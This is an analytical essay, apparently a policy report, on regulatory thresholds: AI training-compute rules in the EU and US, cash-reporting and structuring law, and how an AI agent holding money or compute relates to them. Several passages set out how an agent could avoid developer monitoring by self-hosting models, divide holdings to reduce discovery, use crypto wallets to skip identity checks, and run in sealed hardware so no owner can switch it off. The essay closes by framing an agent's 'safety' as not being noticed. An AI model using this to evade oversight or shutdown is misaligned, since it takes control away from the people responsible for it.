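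A company that modifies someone else's model can itself become a provider. According to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*, the usual test is whether the modification uses more than a third of the original training computation. For Llama 3.1, a third is about 1.3 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. If the agent that runs the coin laundries fine-tuned the model on a million customer messages of 100 tokens each, it would use about 2.4 × 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP, roughly one fifty-thousandth of the amount that would make its principal a provider.

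The first of the two steps in California's law depends on computation alone. The definitions, which Counsel Stack reproduces, cover a developer that has begun training a model and intends to use more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, so a developer can reach the first step before its run has used that much. The total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error, and it counts integer as well as floating-point operations. Counting integer operations closes a possible gap, because some experimental models replace most of their floating-point arithmetic with simpler operations. Erben and colleagues estimate that one such design could reduce the 6 in the formula to as little as 0.16.

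A developer above the first step must publish a report when it releases a new frontier model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. The second step applies if the developer and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. The developer must then also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and regularly send the state summaries of the risks from using its models internally. Civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation apply only above the second step, so the first step adds little burden for a start-up without much revenue.

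New York took longer to settle on a threshold. The first version of its RAISE Act, published by the New York State Senate, defined a frontier model as one trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations at a computing cost above $100 million, or one made by distilling such a model (training a smaller model to imitate it). The legislature later amended the Act to bring it closer to California's. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* treats the state laws, including one in Illinois, as defining frontier models and large frontier developers in much the same way. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) lists all three states' laws as enacted by October 2026. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* gives the 72-hour deadline and adds that the New York and California laws impose duties only on developers. A failed Californian bill, SB 1047, would also have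 covered companies that supply computing power.

Penalties grow with company size in Europe but not in California. In California, a $1 million fine is 0.2% of a $500 million revenue and 0.01% of a $10 billion one. The EU's maximum fine for providers of general-purpose models is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, so a company with €10 billion in turnover could owe €300 million. The step cost of complying shrinks relative to a company's size as the company grows. A company that may break the EU's rules also faces an expected cost from fines, which can grow with its revenue.

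### Federal bills in December 2026

Congress has passed no comparable law, but several bills would create one. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), introduced in July, has three tiers. Each higher tier adds duties to those below it:

| Tier | Who is in it | Added duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone that trains a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations | Model reports and incident reports |
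| Large | Also has over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending | A safety framework, a yearly audit and registration |
| Very large | Also has over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending | Continuing assessment by a licensed outside organisation |

The dollar amounts cover the previous 36 months and include affiliates. A company has to pass both the revenue and the spending test to enter a higher tier, so one that spent $12 billion but earned $4 billion would stay in the middle tier. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, puts about five companies in the top tier. It also explains that the lowest tier has no revenue test because an earlier draft, the Great American AI Act, would have exempted a well-funded laboratory with no products to sell, however large its models. Under the July bill, such a laboratory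 would have to meet the lowest tier's requirements but would never need a yearly audit.

According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the Commerce Secretary could also suspend the development, release or internal use of any frontier model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. That power would apply from the lowest tier. Crossing 10<sup>26</sup> would therefore expose a developer to a shutdown order, though it would add little paperwork. Violating the order could cost up to $10 million a day. Officials could raise the bill's thresholds but not lower them.

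The July bill has been referred to House committees, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). Trahan has since proposed a revision that would leave stronger state laws in place, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic* (2026). If the revision passed, a developer in California could face both federal and state duties at 10<sup>26</sup> operations.

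Lieu's own bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, sets both of its thresholds in dollars. Training the system must have cost more than $100 million at American cloud prices, and a company that offers it to others must have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. At $2.50 per chip-hour, $100 million buys about 5.7 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. If that price halved, the same test would allow twice as much computation, whereas a threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations would not change. Companies covered by the bill would have to be able to shut down their systems and would have to report incidents within 15 days.

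*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the revised FRONTIER Act with two other proposals that would regulate covered developers more strictly. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require a developer to get approval before releasing an advanced model, so a refusal would turn the threshold into a cap on release. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. It would also let officials limit how fast a company's models improve or how much it puts into developing them. These limits could restrict a developer's growth whatever size it had reached. Hashim and colleagues note that most of the draft's measures would not start for 18 months.

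### An agent that only runs models crosses none of them

All the enacted thresholds above apply to the developer of a model and depend on how the model was made. An agent that buys computing power to run copies of an existing model doesn't train anything, so it can't cross them.

Running a model takes about 2 operations per parameter per token, because the parameters don't have to be adjusted. For Llama 3.1, that is 8.1 × 10<sup>11</sup> FLOP per token. If the laundry agent's principal went into other businesses and ran 10,000 copies of the model, each producing 50 tokens a second, the copies would use about 1.3 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP in a year. That exceeds the amount of training compute that triggers the EU's duties for a developer, but the principal would owe none of those duties, and the computation would not count toward Meta's total either.

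Ansari's survey *Beyond Training* (September 2026) examines how the EU's AI Act, Biden's revoked executive order and the British government's voluntary approach treat inference. All three are triggered by training, and none attaches a duty to inference. The survey doesn't cover the state laws, but their definitions have the same limit. Ansari argues that this omission is becoming more serious, because a developer can get better answers from a smaller model by letting it reason for longer or make many attempts. In his illustration, a task that would need a model trained with 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP to answer in one pass might need only one trained with 10<sup>24</sup> if that model used more computation on each answer.

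Some measures partly take use into account. When the Commission decides whether to designate a smaller model, it can consider how many businesses use it. California's law and the FRONTIER Act would have large developers report on risks from internal use, and the Kill Switch bill's revenue test would depend on how much customers pay to use a system. But these measures still apply to whoever developed or sells the model, so a customer wouldn't meet any threshold by increasing its own use, even a thousandfold.

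The developer's duties can still affect the agent indirectly. A developer that must report incidents has a reason to watch its customers, and it can cut off one that looks dangerous. An agent of any size that rents a model through the developer's own service therefore runs some risk of being watched and cut off. If it instead downloads a model like Llama and runs it on other companies' servers, the developer can't see what it does.

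A threshold for inference might be practical. Ansari rates twenty ways of monitoring, verifying or restricting the use of models and finds that fifteen already have some commercial technology. He rates none of them as adequate against a state that runs the models itself. Examining queries would also intrude on privacy, because the government would learn about everyone who uses a model, rather than about the few developers it learns about by counting training runs. Counting only chip-hours, as Egan and Heim proposed for training, would avoid most of that intrusion but would cover harmless and harmful uses alike.

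### How many models are above the thresholds

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI development, identified 33 publicly known models trained with at least 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP and could not rule out another 22. The newest models on its list date from mid-2025, so the number in December 2026 must be much higher. The list counts each large training run once and leaves out later variants.

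The first model above 10<sup>26</sup> in Epoch AI's data was xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025. In May 2025, Epoch AI projected about 30 notable models above that threshold by the start of 2027 (10 in its low scenario and 80 in its high one) and more than 200 by the start of 2030. Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning forecast in 2025 that between 103 and 306 models would exceed the EU's threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> by the end of 2028. These forecasts are uncertain even over short periods. Erben and colleagues projected the number of models above 10<sup>25</sup> at three dates up to August 2026, and their ranges stretched from 25 to 2,007.

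The numbers rise because the computation used in the largest training runs has been growing four- to fivefold a year. At that rate, a threshold set at the size of today's largest run would be only a tenth the size of the largest run about 18 months from now. The regulator then has more models to examine, and most of the additional ones are no longer at the frontier.

Erben and colleagues think that a threshold works best if it covers only the 10 to 20 most advanced models. One way to keep that number steady is to set the threshold at a tenth of the largest known training run. But if one company trained a larger model, its competitors' duties would change, making planning harder. A laboratory could also influence the threshold by choosing when to announce how much computation it had used. They lean towards having an expert body adjust the figure.

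Because algorithms keep improving, raising the threshold could also exempt some models that are more capable than those it used to cover. Erben and colleagues would generally use other rules for such models, because a lower threshold would again cover many old, harmless ones.

### Whether developers stop just below

A developer has a reason to bunch below 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP if the duties above it cost enough. Suppose, using invented figures, that the duties cost $2 million for each model and that each further dollar of training computation brings in 20 cents of profit. The developer then has to spend another $10 million on computation to recover the step cost, so the dominated range runs from 10<sup>25</sup> to about 1.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. A developer that planned to use 1.2 × 10<sup>25</sup> would earn more by cutting its training run to just below the threshold. But training runs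 grow in large steps, and a developer that plans a model four times as large as its last will usually skip the whole range.

It is unknown whether any developers have stopped short for this reason. Epoch AI's list includes several models close to the threshold. Inflection-2 is at 1.0 × 10<sup>25</sup>, Mistral Large and Huawei's Pangu Ultra are at about 1.1 × 10<sup>25</sup>, and Meta reported slightly less than 10<sup>25</sup> for its video model, Movie Gen. These figures can't show an effect of the law, because the EU's duties for general-purpose models took effect on August 2, 2025, after developers had trained almost all the models on the list.

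The estimates are also too rough to show bunching. The economists who found it in Pakistan had exact incomes from tax returns, while Epoch AI often has to infer computation from a model's test scores, a method that is wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. Errors that large would hide a cluster of models at 9.8 × 10<sup>24</sup>. Regulators will have better figures only if developers report them accurately, and Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, found that the EU, American and British approaches all relied on developers' own reports without an independent technical check. Unlike a bank counting a customer's cash, a developer counts its own training run and takes on the added obligations if it crosses the threshold.

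Developers may also find it easier to change how they train than to stop short of the threshold. A company could fine-tune an existing model, reuse parts of one, or use more computation at inference, each of which can produce a capable model with less counted training compute. Researchers who looked only for a spike in models below the threshold would miss these changes.

### A first filter that makes mistakes

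The usual defence of these thresholds is that they are only a first filter. Heim and Koessler argued in 2024 that training computation can help a government choose which models to examine, but should not by itself determine what a developer has to do about their risks. Computation is known before release, and an outsider can check it without seeing the model. It also rises with cost, so the duties fall mainly on companies that can afford them. Cravath's *Beyond FLOPs* (2026) lists other possible measures, including test scores, revenue, and the numbers of users and parameters. But test scores and user numbers become known too late, and the number of parameters doesn't reflect how long the training lasted.

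Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher, is the best-known critic of these thresholds. In Ansari's summary, she argues that the relationship between training computation and risk is unstable, and that more computation doesn't always mean more risk. She also objects that thresholds ignore what users do with a model after training.

Later work supports part of this criticism. Erben and colleagues examined a version of Llama 3.1 405B that other researchers had trained further on people's preferences between answers. The step they studied used about 5 × 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP, roughly one eighty-thousandth of the original training computation, and the average test score rose from 58.2 to 61.2. That gain was small, but Erben and colleagues warn that such methods can improve particular abilities much more, including dangerous ones. Training that teaches models to reason step by step makes the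 problem worse. Epoch AI could not infer the training computation of OpenAI's o1 and o3 from their scores, because these models also use a lot of computation on each answer.

A filter can still be justified despite many of these objections if its mistakes do little harm. When a harmless model crosses the threshold, the loss is roughly the step cost, which is small if the developer only has to publish a report. When a dangerous model stays below the threshold, officials need another way to regulate it, such as the Commission's power to designate smaller models. Hooker's criticism therefore applies less strongly to California's first step than to the EU's 10<sup>25</sup> threshold, above which a developer must meet expensive obligations unless it can show that its model is an exception. The defence also assumes that someone examines the models that the filter selects. A regulator could do that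 for 15 models, but with 300 it might only have time to collect the forms.

### Measuring the company instead of the model

In 2025, Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed a trigger based on the company instead of the model. Regulation would cover the large companies that develop the most advanced AI, identified by a feature such as how much they spend on AI research and development. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that many risks depend on how a company behaves across all its models, such as how well it protects its secrets and how it uses its systems internally before release. A threshold for single models can miss these risks if the company changes its training methods.

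The proposal would apply the threshold to a company's spending over time instead of the computation used to train a single model. A company that trained seventy models with 9 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP each would never cross the EU's 10<sup>25</sup> threshold, although the computation would cost about $1.1 billion in total. A spending threshold of $1 billion would cover that company, and would also include spending on discarded experiments and researchers' salaries. Officials could check much of this spending in the company's accounts without having to decide which operations belong to which model.

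Spending also has weaknesses as a measure. It is a poor guide to the risk from a small company that finds a cheap way to build a dangerous model, and accountants can disagree about what counts as AI development. A company-wide threshold could also produce a larger step cost than a model threshold, since crossing it brings every project under the rules. But a company could no longer avoid the duties by redesigning one training run. It would have to spend less overall, and a fast-growing company is unlikely to do that to save the cost of an audit.

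American legislators have combined the two approaches. California's second step and the upper tiers of the FRONTIER Act measure the company, but only after it has trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. They therefore do not cover an agent that runs other developers' models, however much it spends. Such an agent might remain uncovered even if Congress removed the training test, because the U.S. House bill defines development spending as money for developing, training, fine-tuning, modifying, securing or evaluating AI. The definition does not mention the cost of running a finished model, which would be most of such an agent's spending.

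## Dividing holdings and the rules that add them together

Every threshold applies to a unit that the law defines, such as one customer's cash in a day, one model, or one company and its affiliates. If the law counted each company separately, a principal that split its holdings among several companies might keep each one below the threshold. It would then avoid the step cost but have to pay for the extra companies.

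### When division costs less than the step

In the earlier example, an agent's principal pays $2,000 a year if the agent holds more than $100,000. Suppose the rule counts each company separately and each extra company costs $500 a year in fees and accounts. Dividing $350,000 so that no company holds more than $100,000 takes four companies. The three extra ones cost $1,500 a year, so the principal saves $500. Dividing $600,000 the same way takes six companies, and the five extra ones cost $2,500, so the principal would do better to leave the money in one company and pay the $2,000.

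Let n be the number of companies that the principal needs, which is the amount held divided by $100,000 and rounded up. Its lowest possible cost is

the smaller of $2,000 and $500 × (n − 1).

| Amount held | Companies needed | Cost of dividing | Cost of staying whole |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | 1 | $0 | $0 |
| $110,000 | 2 | $500 | $2,000 |
| $350,000 | 4 | $1,500 | $2,000 |
| $450,000 | 5 | $2,000 | $2,000 |
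| $600,000 | 6 | $2,500 | $2,000 |
| $1,000,000 | 10 | $4,500 | $2,000 |

Division replaces a single $2,000 jump with a series of $500 jumps, one for each further $100,000. The cost rises by an average of half a cent per dollar held, which hardly matters to an agent that makes 10 cents on each dollar. The dominated range above $100,000 shrinks from $20,000 to $5,000, though similar short ranges appear above $200,000, $300,000 and $400,000. Above $500,000, division costs more than the step, so the principal pays the single $2,000 step however much more the agent holds.

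With a kink or a cap, dividing holdings can be worthwhile at any size. If the rule charged 2 cents for each dollar above $100,000, a single company with $600,000 would owe $10,000, while the five extra companies would still cost only $2,500. The saving would keep growing with the holdings. Under a cap of $100,000, a law-abiding principal can't pay to keep more than that in one company. To hold $10 million, it would need 100 companies, at an extra cost of $49,500 a year. A cap that counted each company separately would therefore work like a charge of about half a cent per dollar.

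These results depend on the $500. If an extra company cost more than $2,000 a year, dividing to avoid the step would never pay.

### How division changes the risk of discovery

Suppose one company holds $1 million, and each year there is a 5% chance that someone notices the money and takes or freezes it. The expected loss is $50,000. Now suppose that ten companies hold $100,000 each, and each has its own independent 5% chance of being noticed. The chance that at least one is noticed is

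1 − 0.95<sup>10</sup> ≈ 40%.

Each discovery costs only $100,000, so the expected loss is still $50,000. The principal loses something much more often but almost never loses everything.

This protection disappears if the companies are linked so that whoever finds one can find the rest. The principal then has a 40% chance of losing the whole $1 million, and its expected loss rises to about $400,000, eight times what it was before the division. The expected loss would return to $50,000 only if each small company were about a tenth as likely to attract notice as the single large one was.

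A common cause can also expose all ten companies at once. If they use the same bank and it reviews all its customers together, it may notice all of them or none. The chance of losing everything is then 5%, the same as for the single company, and the principal has paid $4,500 without reducing that risk. Copies of one AI agent might have the same weakness if they behave alike.

Links are hard to avoid because the same links make it cheap to divide holdings. Ten companies that share an office, a bookkeeper and a bank account cost little more to run than one, but anyone who looks at the rent or the payroll can see that they belong together.

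### How the law adds separate amounts together

An aggregation rule adds separate amounts together before comparing them with a threshold. For cash, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Aggregation* treats all of a bank's US branches as one. The bank adds together all the cash transactions in a day that it knows are by or for the same person. Night, weekend and holiday deposits count toward the next business day's total. If the coin laundries put $4,000 a day into the bank's night safe from Friday to Sunday, the bank counts $12,000 on Monday and files a report.

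The words "by or for" cover both the person who carries the money and the person who owns it. FinCEN's *Currency Transaction Report Aggregation for Businesses with Common Ownership* (2012) gives the example of an employee who puts $5,000 into a personal account and later that day deposits $6,000 for an employer. The bank must report the combined $11,000 because the same person made both deposits, even though the money belongs to two parties.

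Banks presume that separately incorporated businesses are independent, even if one person owns them all, so common ownership alone isn't enough to combine their cash. But a bank can conclude otherwise from what it learns in the ordinary course of business. Signs that companies are not independent include sharing both staff and an address, or repeatedly paying one company's expenses from another's account. Once a bank decides that two companies operate as one, it must add their cash together from then on.

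This test makes division more expensive. The signs FinCEN lists are mostly ways of saving money, so companies that the bank would count separately may need their own staff, premises and finances. If that costs $30,000 a year instead of $500, nobody would divide a business to avoid a $2,000 step. Someone who owns a laundry and a restaurant may run them separately anyway, and the bank then counts their cash separately even though the owner didn't divide anything to avoid a report.

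Banks can apply the test only if they know who owns what. A FinCEN proposal of November 17, 2026 would keep their duty to identify a company's main owners, according to National Law Review's *FinCEN’s Proposed CDD Rule*. However, a bank verifies only the identities of the named owners. It may take the customer's word that they own the company unless it has reason for doubt.

The duty to aggregate also covers only transactions the bank knows about. FinCEN's *Currency Transaction Reporting* (2001), a ruling about two banks with the same parent company, required a bank to include a customer's deposits at its sister bank only if its staff knew about them or its existing systems showed them. The cash rule also never combines deposits from different business days. Congress made deliberate use of these gaps a crime.

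### The crime of avoiding a report

Structuring means arranging cash transactions to avoid a report. Congress made it a crime in 1986, after several courts had refused to punish it under older laws. FinCEN's definition depends on the purpose of the transactions and covers any amount of cash, at one or more institutions, on one or more days. The laundries do nothing wrong if they deposit $9,000 because that is what they took in, but they break the law if they take in $11,000 and hold back $2,000 to avoid the report, even if the money is clean and they deposit the $2,000 the next day.

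The U.S. Code's *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited* raises the maximum prison sentence from five years to ten if the offender is also breaking another federal law, or if the structuring is part of a pattern of illegal activity involving more than $100,000 in 12 months. The offence also covers attempts to avoid the lower thresholds in FinCEN's orders for particular areas.

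The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994). In October 1988, Waldemar Ratzlaf ran up a debt of $160,000 playing blackjack at a casino in Reno, Nevada. A week later he returned with $100,000 in cash. The casino told him that it had to report cash payments above $10,000 but could accept a cashier's cheque for the full debt without a report, and it sent an employee with him to nearby banks. The banks also had to report large cash transactions, so Ratzlaf bought several cheques for less than $10,000 each. Prosecutors did not claim that the cash came from crime. A jury convicted him of structuring, and the judge fined him and sentenced him to prison.

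The law at the time punished people who broke the rule "willfully". The Court held, by five votes to four, that prosecutors had to prove Ratzlaf knew structuring was illegal, not just that he knew about the reports and wanted to avoid them. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg wrote for the majority that people may divide cash for reasons that are not wicked. A shop owner might bring in $9,500 twice a week because she fears a tax audit, and someone else might worry that a report would attract burglars.

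Ginsburg also pointed out that people may lawfully divide payments to stay below other thresholds. An 1862 law created a step cost by putting a two-cent duty on cheques for $20 or more. The Court accepted in 1873 that someone who owed $20 could write two $10 cheques and pay no duty.

Justice Harry Blackmun thought the comparison with taxes failed. Tax law contains many thresholds and can still serve its purpose when people arrange their affairs around them. A cash report exists only to give the government information, and someone who avoids the report deprives the government of all that information. Blackmun predicted that the decision would make most structuring prosecutions difficult or impossible.

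He was right about many of the pending ones. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *2033. Structuring*, part of a manual for prosecutors, the government had to drop many cases because investigators had not collected evidence of what the defendants knew about the law. Congress removed the word "willfully" from the offence in September 1994, less than nine months after the decision. Since then, prosecutors have had to prove only that a defendant acted to avoid the report.

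### Why staying just below a threshold is not safe

Deposits that appear designed to avoid a cash report can lead to a suspicious activity report instead. Banks can look at deposits over weeks or months, so these reports cover patterns that the same-day rule misses.

An honest customer usually has more to lose from suspicion than from a cash report. At GAO's average cost, a year of daily reports on the laundries cost their bank $850. Suppose, using invented figures, that holding deposits down to avoid those reports added a 10% chance of an investigation costing the laundries $20,000 in legal fees and lost time. The expected cost would be $2,000, more than twice the cost of the reports, even without counting the risk of prison. Depositing each day's full takings would be cheaper for the laundries.

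Some businesses really do take in a little under $10,000 a day. Under FinCEN's *Frequently Asked Questions Regarding Suspicious Activity Reporting Requirements* (2025), issued in October with the federal bank regulators, a bank does not have to file a suspicious activity report just because a customer's transactions are at or near $10,000. It must file only if it knows, suspects or has reason to suspect that the customer is trying to avoid the cash report. It also does not have to record why it decided not to file.

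The guidance did not change the law. According to Morrison Foerster's *FinCEN Streamlines SAR Guidance*, it was meant to stop banks from filing defensively, and John Hurley, a Treasury under secretary, called the time and money spent on structuring reports about legitimate businesses inefficient and unnecessary. Banks may still use software to look for structuring, and a customer's behaviour can give them reason for suspicion. At some banks, for instance, Ratzlaf and his wife tried to buy two cheques at once and cancelled when they heard the bank would have to file a report.

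FinCEN still wants structuring reported. When it renewed the $1,000 order for parts of Texas and New Mexico in September 2026, it encouraged businesses to report transactions that appeared structured to avoid that threshold, even where they had no duty to do so, according to National Law Review. The guidance therefore makes the range just below $10,000 safer only for businesses whose takings happen to fall there.

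### Seizures of lawful money

The strongest evidence against the structuring law is how the IRS used it. Under civil forfeiture, the government can take property connected with an offence without convicting the owner. From 2005 to 2012, the IRS seized more than $242 million in over 2,500 cases of suspected structuring, according to data obtained by the Institute for Justice, a law firm that campaigns against civil forfeiture.

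The Treasury's inspector general for tax administration later examined a random sample of cases from fiscal years 2012 to 2014 and published the results in *Criminal Investigation Enforced Structuring Laws Primarily Against Legal Source Funds* (2017). Auditors could establish the source of the money in 278 investigations. In 252 of them, or 91%, they found no sign of an illegal source or of any crime besides the alleged structuring and, in 21 cases, tax violations. Most of the owners ran businesses that handle a lot of cash, such as shops, restaurants and petrol stations.

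In the 231 cases with neither an illegal source nor a tax violation, the government kept $17.1 million, an average of about $74,000 per case. Investigators relied mainly on the pattern of deposits or withdrawals and usually interviewed the owners only after seizing the money. In 54 investigations the owners gave realistic explanations, and in 43 of those the auditors found no evidence that the IRS had considered the explanations. Only one owner in the 252 cases contested the seizure until a judge decided it, and she won because the government had missed a deadline.

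The money also gave agencies a reason to pursue easy cases. State and local police forces that helped with an investigation could receive up to 80% of what the government kept. The auditors found that some prosecutors' offices encouraged "quick hit" seizures, followed by a negotiated settlement, to save resources for other work.

In October 2014, the IRS changed its policy so that it would no longer seize lawfully earned money for structuring alone unless the circumstances were exceptional and a senior official approved. The Justice Department announced similar limits in March 2015. IRS investigations with civil seizures for structuring had already fallen from 241 in fiscal 2012 to 171 in 2014, and they fell to 22 in 2015. Starting in June 2016, the IRS wrote to about 1,860 owners who might be able to get their money back.

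In 2019, Congress barred the IRS from seizing property for structuring unless the property came from an illegal source or someone structured it to conceal another crime. Owners can demand a hearing, and the IRS must return the property unless a court finds probable cause, normally within 30 days. But the limit applies only to the IRS, and a court that convicts someone of structuring must still order them to forfeit all the money involved.

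The abuses are a good argument against seizing money based on a deposit pattern, but a weaker one against the offence itself. Without the offence, anyone who knew about the $10,000 threshold could avoid it by making a second trip to the bank, at the cost of a few dollars of an employee's time. The reports would mostly cover people who didn't know about the threshold or had no reason to care, as Blackmun feared. The 2019 law keeps the offence but removes much of the incentive to look for honest businesses to seize money from.

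It does not help Ginsburg's shop owner, who could still go to prison for trying to avoid an audit without knowing that this was a crime. A warning at the counter would reduce that risk cheaply. In 1988 the Treasury proposed requiring banks to tell customers about the offence, but it withdrew the proposal the following year.

### Which thresholds remain steps

Even when a holder could split its holdings, a threshold remains a step if the law adds the parts back together, or if the parts combined are worth much less than the whole.

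| Threshold | What counts together | Can division remove the step? |
|---|---|---|
| $10,000 cash report | One person's cash at a bank in a business day | No, because dividing cash for this purpose is a crime |
| $10,000 in foreign accounts | All of a holder's foreign accounts | Not by opening more accounts |
| 12,000,000 TPP for restricted companies | Linked data centres, and perhaps several customers | Not between linked data centres |
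| 10<sup>25</sup> or 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in training | The computation for one model | Not for someone who wants one large model |
| $500 million revenue in California's AI law | A developer and its affiliates | Not by moving revenue to an affiliate |

Training thresholds work without an aggregation rule. Ten models trained with 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP each are generally no substitute for one trained with 10<sup>26</sup>, so a developer that divides the computation doesn't get the model it wanted. Running finished models (inference) is different, because ten small groups of chips can serve customers about as well as one large group. If a law set an inference threshold for each site and did not add the sites together, a developer could spread its chips across more sites and replace the step cost with a series of small costs for opening them.

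Money is even easier to divide than chips, since ten accounts of $100,000 can buy the same things as one of $1 million. A threshold on money therefore depends almost entirely on the law to stop people from avoiding it by dividing their holdings. Identity checks help because each new company must go through one to open an account, which adds to the cost of dividing money and gives the bank a chance to see that the same person is behind all the companies.

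## What differs when the holder is an AI agent

An AI agent has no legal existence of its own, so it can't own a bank balance, sign a contract for servers or go to prison for structuring. Someone else has to pass the identity check for every new account. The first threshold the agent meets depends on whom it acts for, if anyone.

| Situation | Customer in law | Who bears the cost of a step | Where the first step lies |
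|---|---|---|---|
| The agent spends through its principal's accounts | The principal | The principal and its bank | At account opening, which the principal has already completed |
| The agent controls a crypto wallet for a person | Nobody on the blockchain, but the person at an exchange | The person and the exchange | Where the person turns crypto into ordinary money |
| The agent acts against its principal | The principal, who may not know | The principal | Wherever the principal is watching |
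| The agent has no principal | Nobody, or someone whose name the agent uses | The agent and anyone it deceives | At the first account |

### Spending through a principal's accounts

When the agent that runs the coin laundries pays a detergent supplier, the bank's customer is the company that owns the laundries. The rules on cash, wires and suspicious transactions apply as they would if an employee had paid. The agent doesn't have to pass an identity check because the company passed one years ago.

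But an employee can usually show that the boss approved a payment. Most payment systems require every payment order to trace back to the account holder or its legally recognised agent, according to *How Agentic AI Will Reshape Payments*, an April 2026 International Monetary Fund (IMF) note by Davidovic and Tourpe. An instruction to keep the laundries stocked doesn't clearly authorise any particular payment. One solution is a mandate, a digitally signed record of what an AI agent may buy, how much it may spend and on whose behalf. The agent is free to reason about what to buy, but fixed rules check each payment against the mandate before any money moves.

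Mandates create private thresholds that an agent may reach long before a legal one. Freshfields' *Agentic AI in the payments chain* (2026) describes prepaid "AI wallets" that cap an agent's spending at a fixed budget, which it can use without asking anyone. Davidovic and Tourpe discuss requiring a person to approve transactions above a certain size, which creates a step. If the laundry agent can pay up to $5,000 by itself, buying a $5,200 washing machine might have to wait until the owner returns on Monday. The agent could avoid the wait by paying in two instalments, so a mandate needs its own aggregation rule.

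Speed can also attract scrutiny. Many banks' fraud systems raise an alert when an account makes numerous payments in quick succession, because thieves often do this with a stolen account. An agent that pays 40 suppliers in ten seconds looks much the same. Freshfields expect banks to need software that can recognise an authorised agent, perhaps by checking its identity and the customer's original instruction. Until a bank has this, it may block an honest agent's payments even when the amounts are far below any reporting threshold.

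It's also unclear who pays when an agent makes a mistake. Clifford Chance's *roundtable on agentic payments and the emerging regulatory landscape* (2026) records the view that there is no legally recognised framework for delegating payment authority to an AI agent, unless the agent's acts count as those of a legal person. GLEIF (2026), a foundation that oversees identity codes for companies, thinks existing law can allocate responsibility and that the open questions are how to authorise, control and supervise agents. Both could be right, since a court can decide who pays for a mistake even if no statute sets out how to authorise an agent beforehand. Davidovic and Tourpe are less confident than GLEIF. They think that when an agent sends money to the wrong place, it is hard to tell under current rules whether the payment was unauthorised or the customer was careless.

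Freshfields suggest that British regulators might borrow from their rules on fraudsters who trick people into making payments. Under those rules, a consumer's payment firm must usually refund them up to £85,000, and the firm that received the money bears half the cost. If the same approach covered agents, consumers would bear any loss above £85,000, so one whose agent lost £200,000 in a single payment could be out of pocket by £115,000.

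### Holding money in a crypto wallet

A crypto wallet contains the secret keys that move coins on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain together. Any person or program can create a wallet without giving a name. Gong (2026) points out in *Agent-to-Agent Finance* that an agent can't simply appear as a party to a transaction in regulated finance, because someone has to open an account, pass identity checks and accept liability. On a blockchain, software can already control an address and trade from it. Gong still treats a person or institution as the legal principal, but the blockchain doesn't record who that is.

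Identity checks apply again when the money leaves the blockchain. Marino and Juels (2025), in *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts*, identify the main points of control as exchanges, crypto cash machines and custodial wallets, where a company keeps the keys for its customers. To turn $50,000 of an agent's crypto into dollars at an exchange that follows the rules, the person behind the agent has to prove who they are. The exchange does most of the paperwork, as a bank would. But some exchanges enforce the rules poorly, and services called mixers can hide where coins came from.

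Until then, a wallet can grow without crossing any of the reporting thresholds for money, now that FinCEN has dropped its proposal on privately held wallets. An agent called Terminal of Truths received a wallet containing a joke cryptocurrency and helped push the wallet's value above $1 million by promoting the coin. An agent may also be able to delay the first step by spending crypto directly. A payment standard called x402 lets websites charge agents in stablecoins, so an agent could buy data or computing power from any supplier that accepts them.

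Avoiding the identity check can make money more expensive to protect, because nobody can reverse a payment on most blockchains. Marino and Juels describe an agent called Lobstar Wilde that meant to tip someone $100 but sent tokens worth $450,000. Another agent, AIxbt, lost about $100,000 when an attacker gave it commands. A bank might have stopped or recovered either payment.

Companies that issue stablecoins can often freeze them, so an agent that wants a steady dollar value has to accept that risk. It can avoid the risk by holding a currency such as ether, but ether's price may halve.

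### Whether a wallet puts an agent beyond control

Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, see promise in payments that avoid the "human-ownership model" of ordinary finance, but they want the crypto industry to demonstrate the benefits with numbers. They also list "unstoppable autonomous agents" among the dangers of combining crypto and AI, and say researchers still need to find out which such threats are realistic. Marino and Juels go further, arguing that it may be impossible even in principle to identify or disable an agent that uses a pseudonym and runs on a decentralised network.

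The main objection is that a wallet only stores money. The agent's model has to run on a server, and whoever operates the server can switch it off. An agent with $1 million in crypto and a single cloud account is therefore as easy to stop as one with no money. It could pay for backups with several providers, but each provider could still switch off the copy it hosts.

Some developers are trying to remove this weakness. They can run an agent inside a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a chip that hides a program and its data even from the machine's owner. The owner can still unplug the machine, but may not know what it's running. If many unrelated owners provide such machines, no single owner can stop an agent that moves between them. Marino and Juels cite a partnership between the crypto projects ElizaOS and Oasis that lets developers deploy agents in roughly this way.

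For now, the objection holds for most agents. Allen and colleagues report that decentralised infrastructure has not yet gained real adoption in mainstream AI, and they want proper comparisons of its cost with that of ordinary data centres. But an operator can't switch off an agent it hasn't noticed, and it may not want to lose a customer that pays on time. The agent's safety therefore depends mostly on how likely it is to be noticed.

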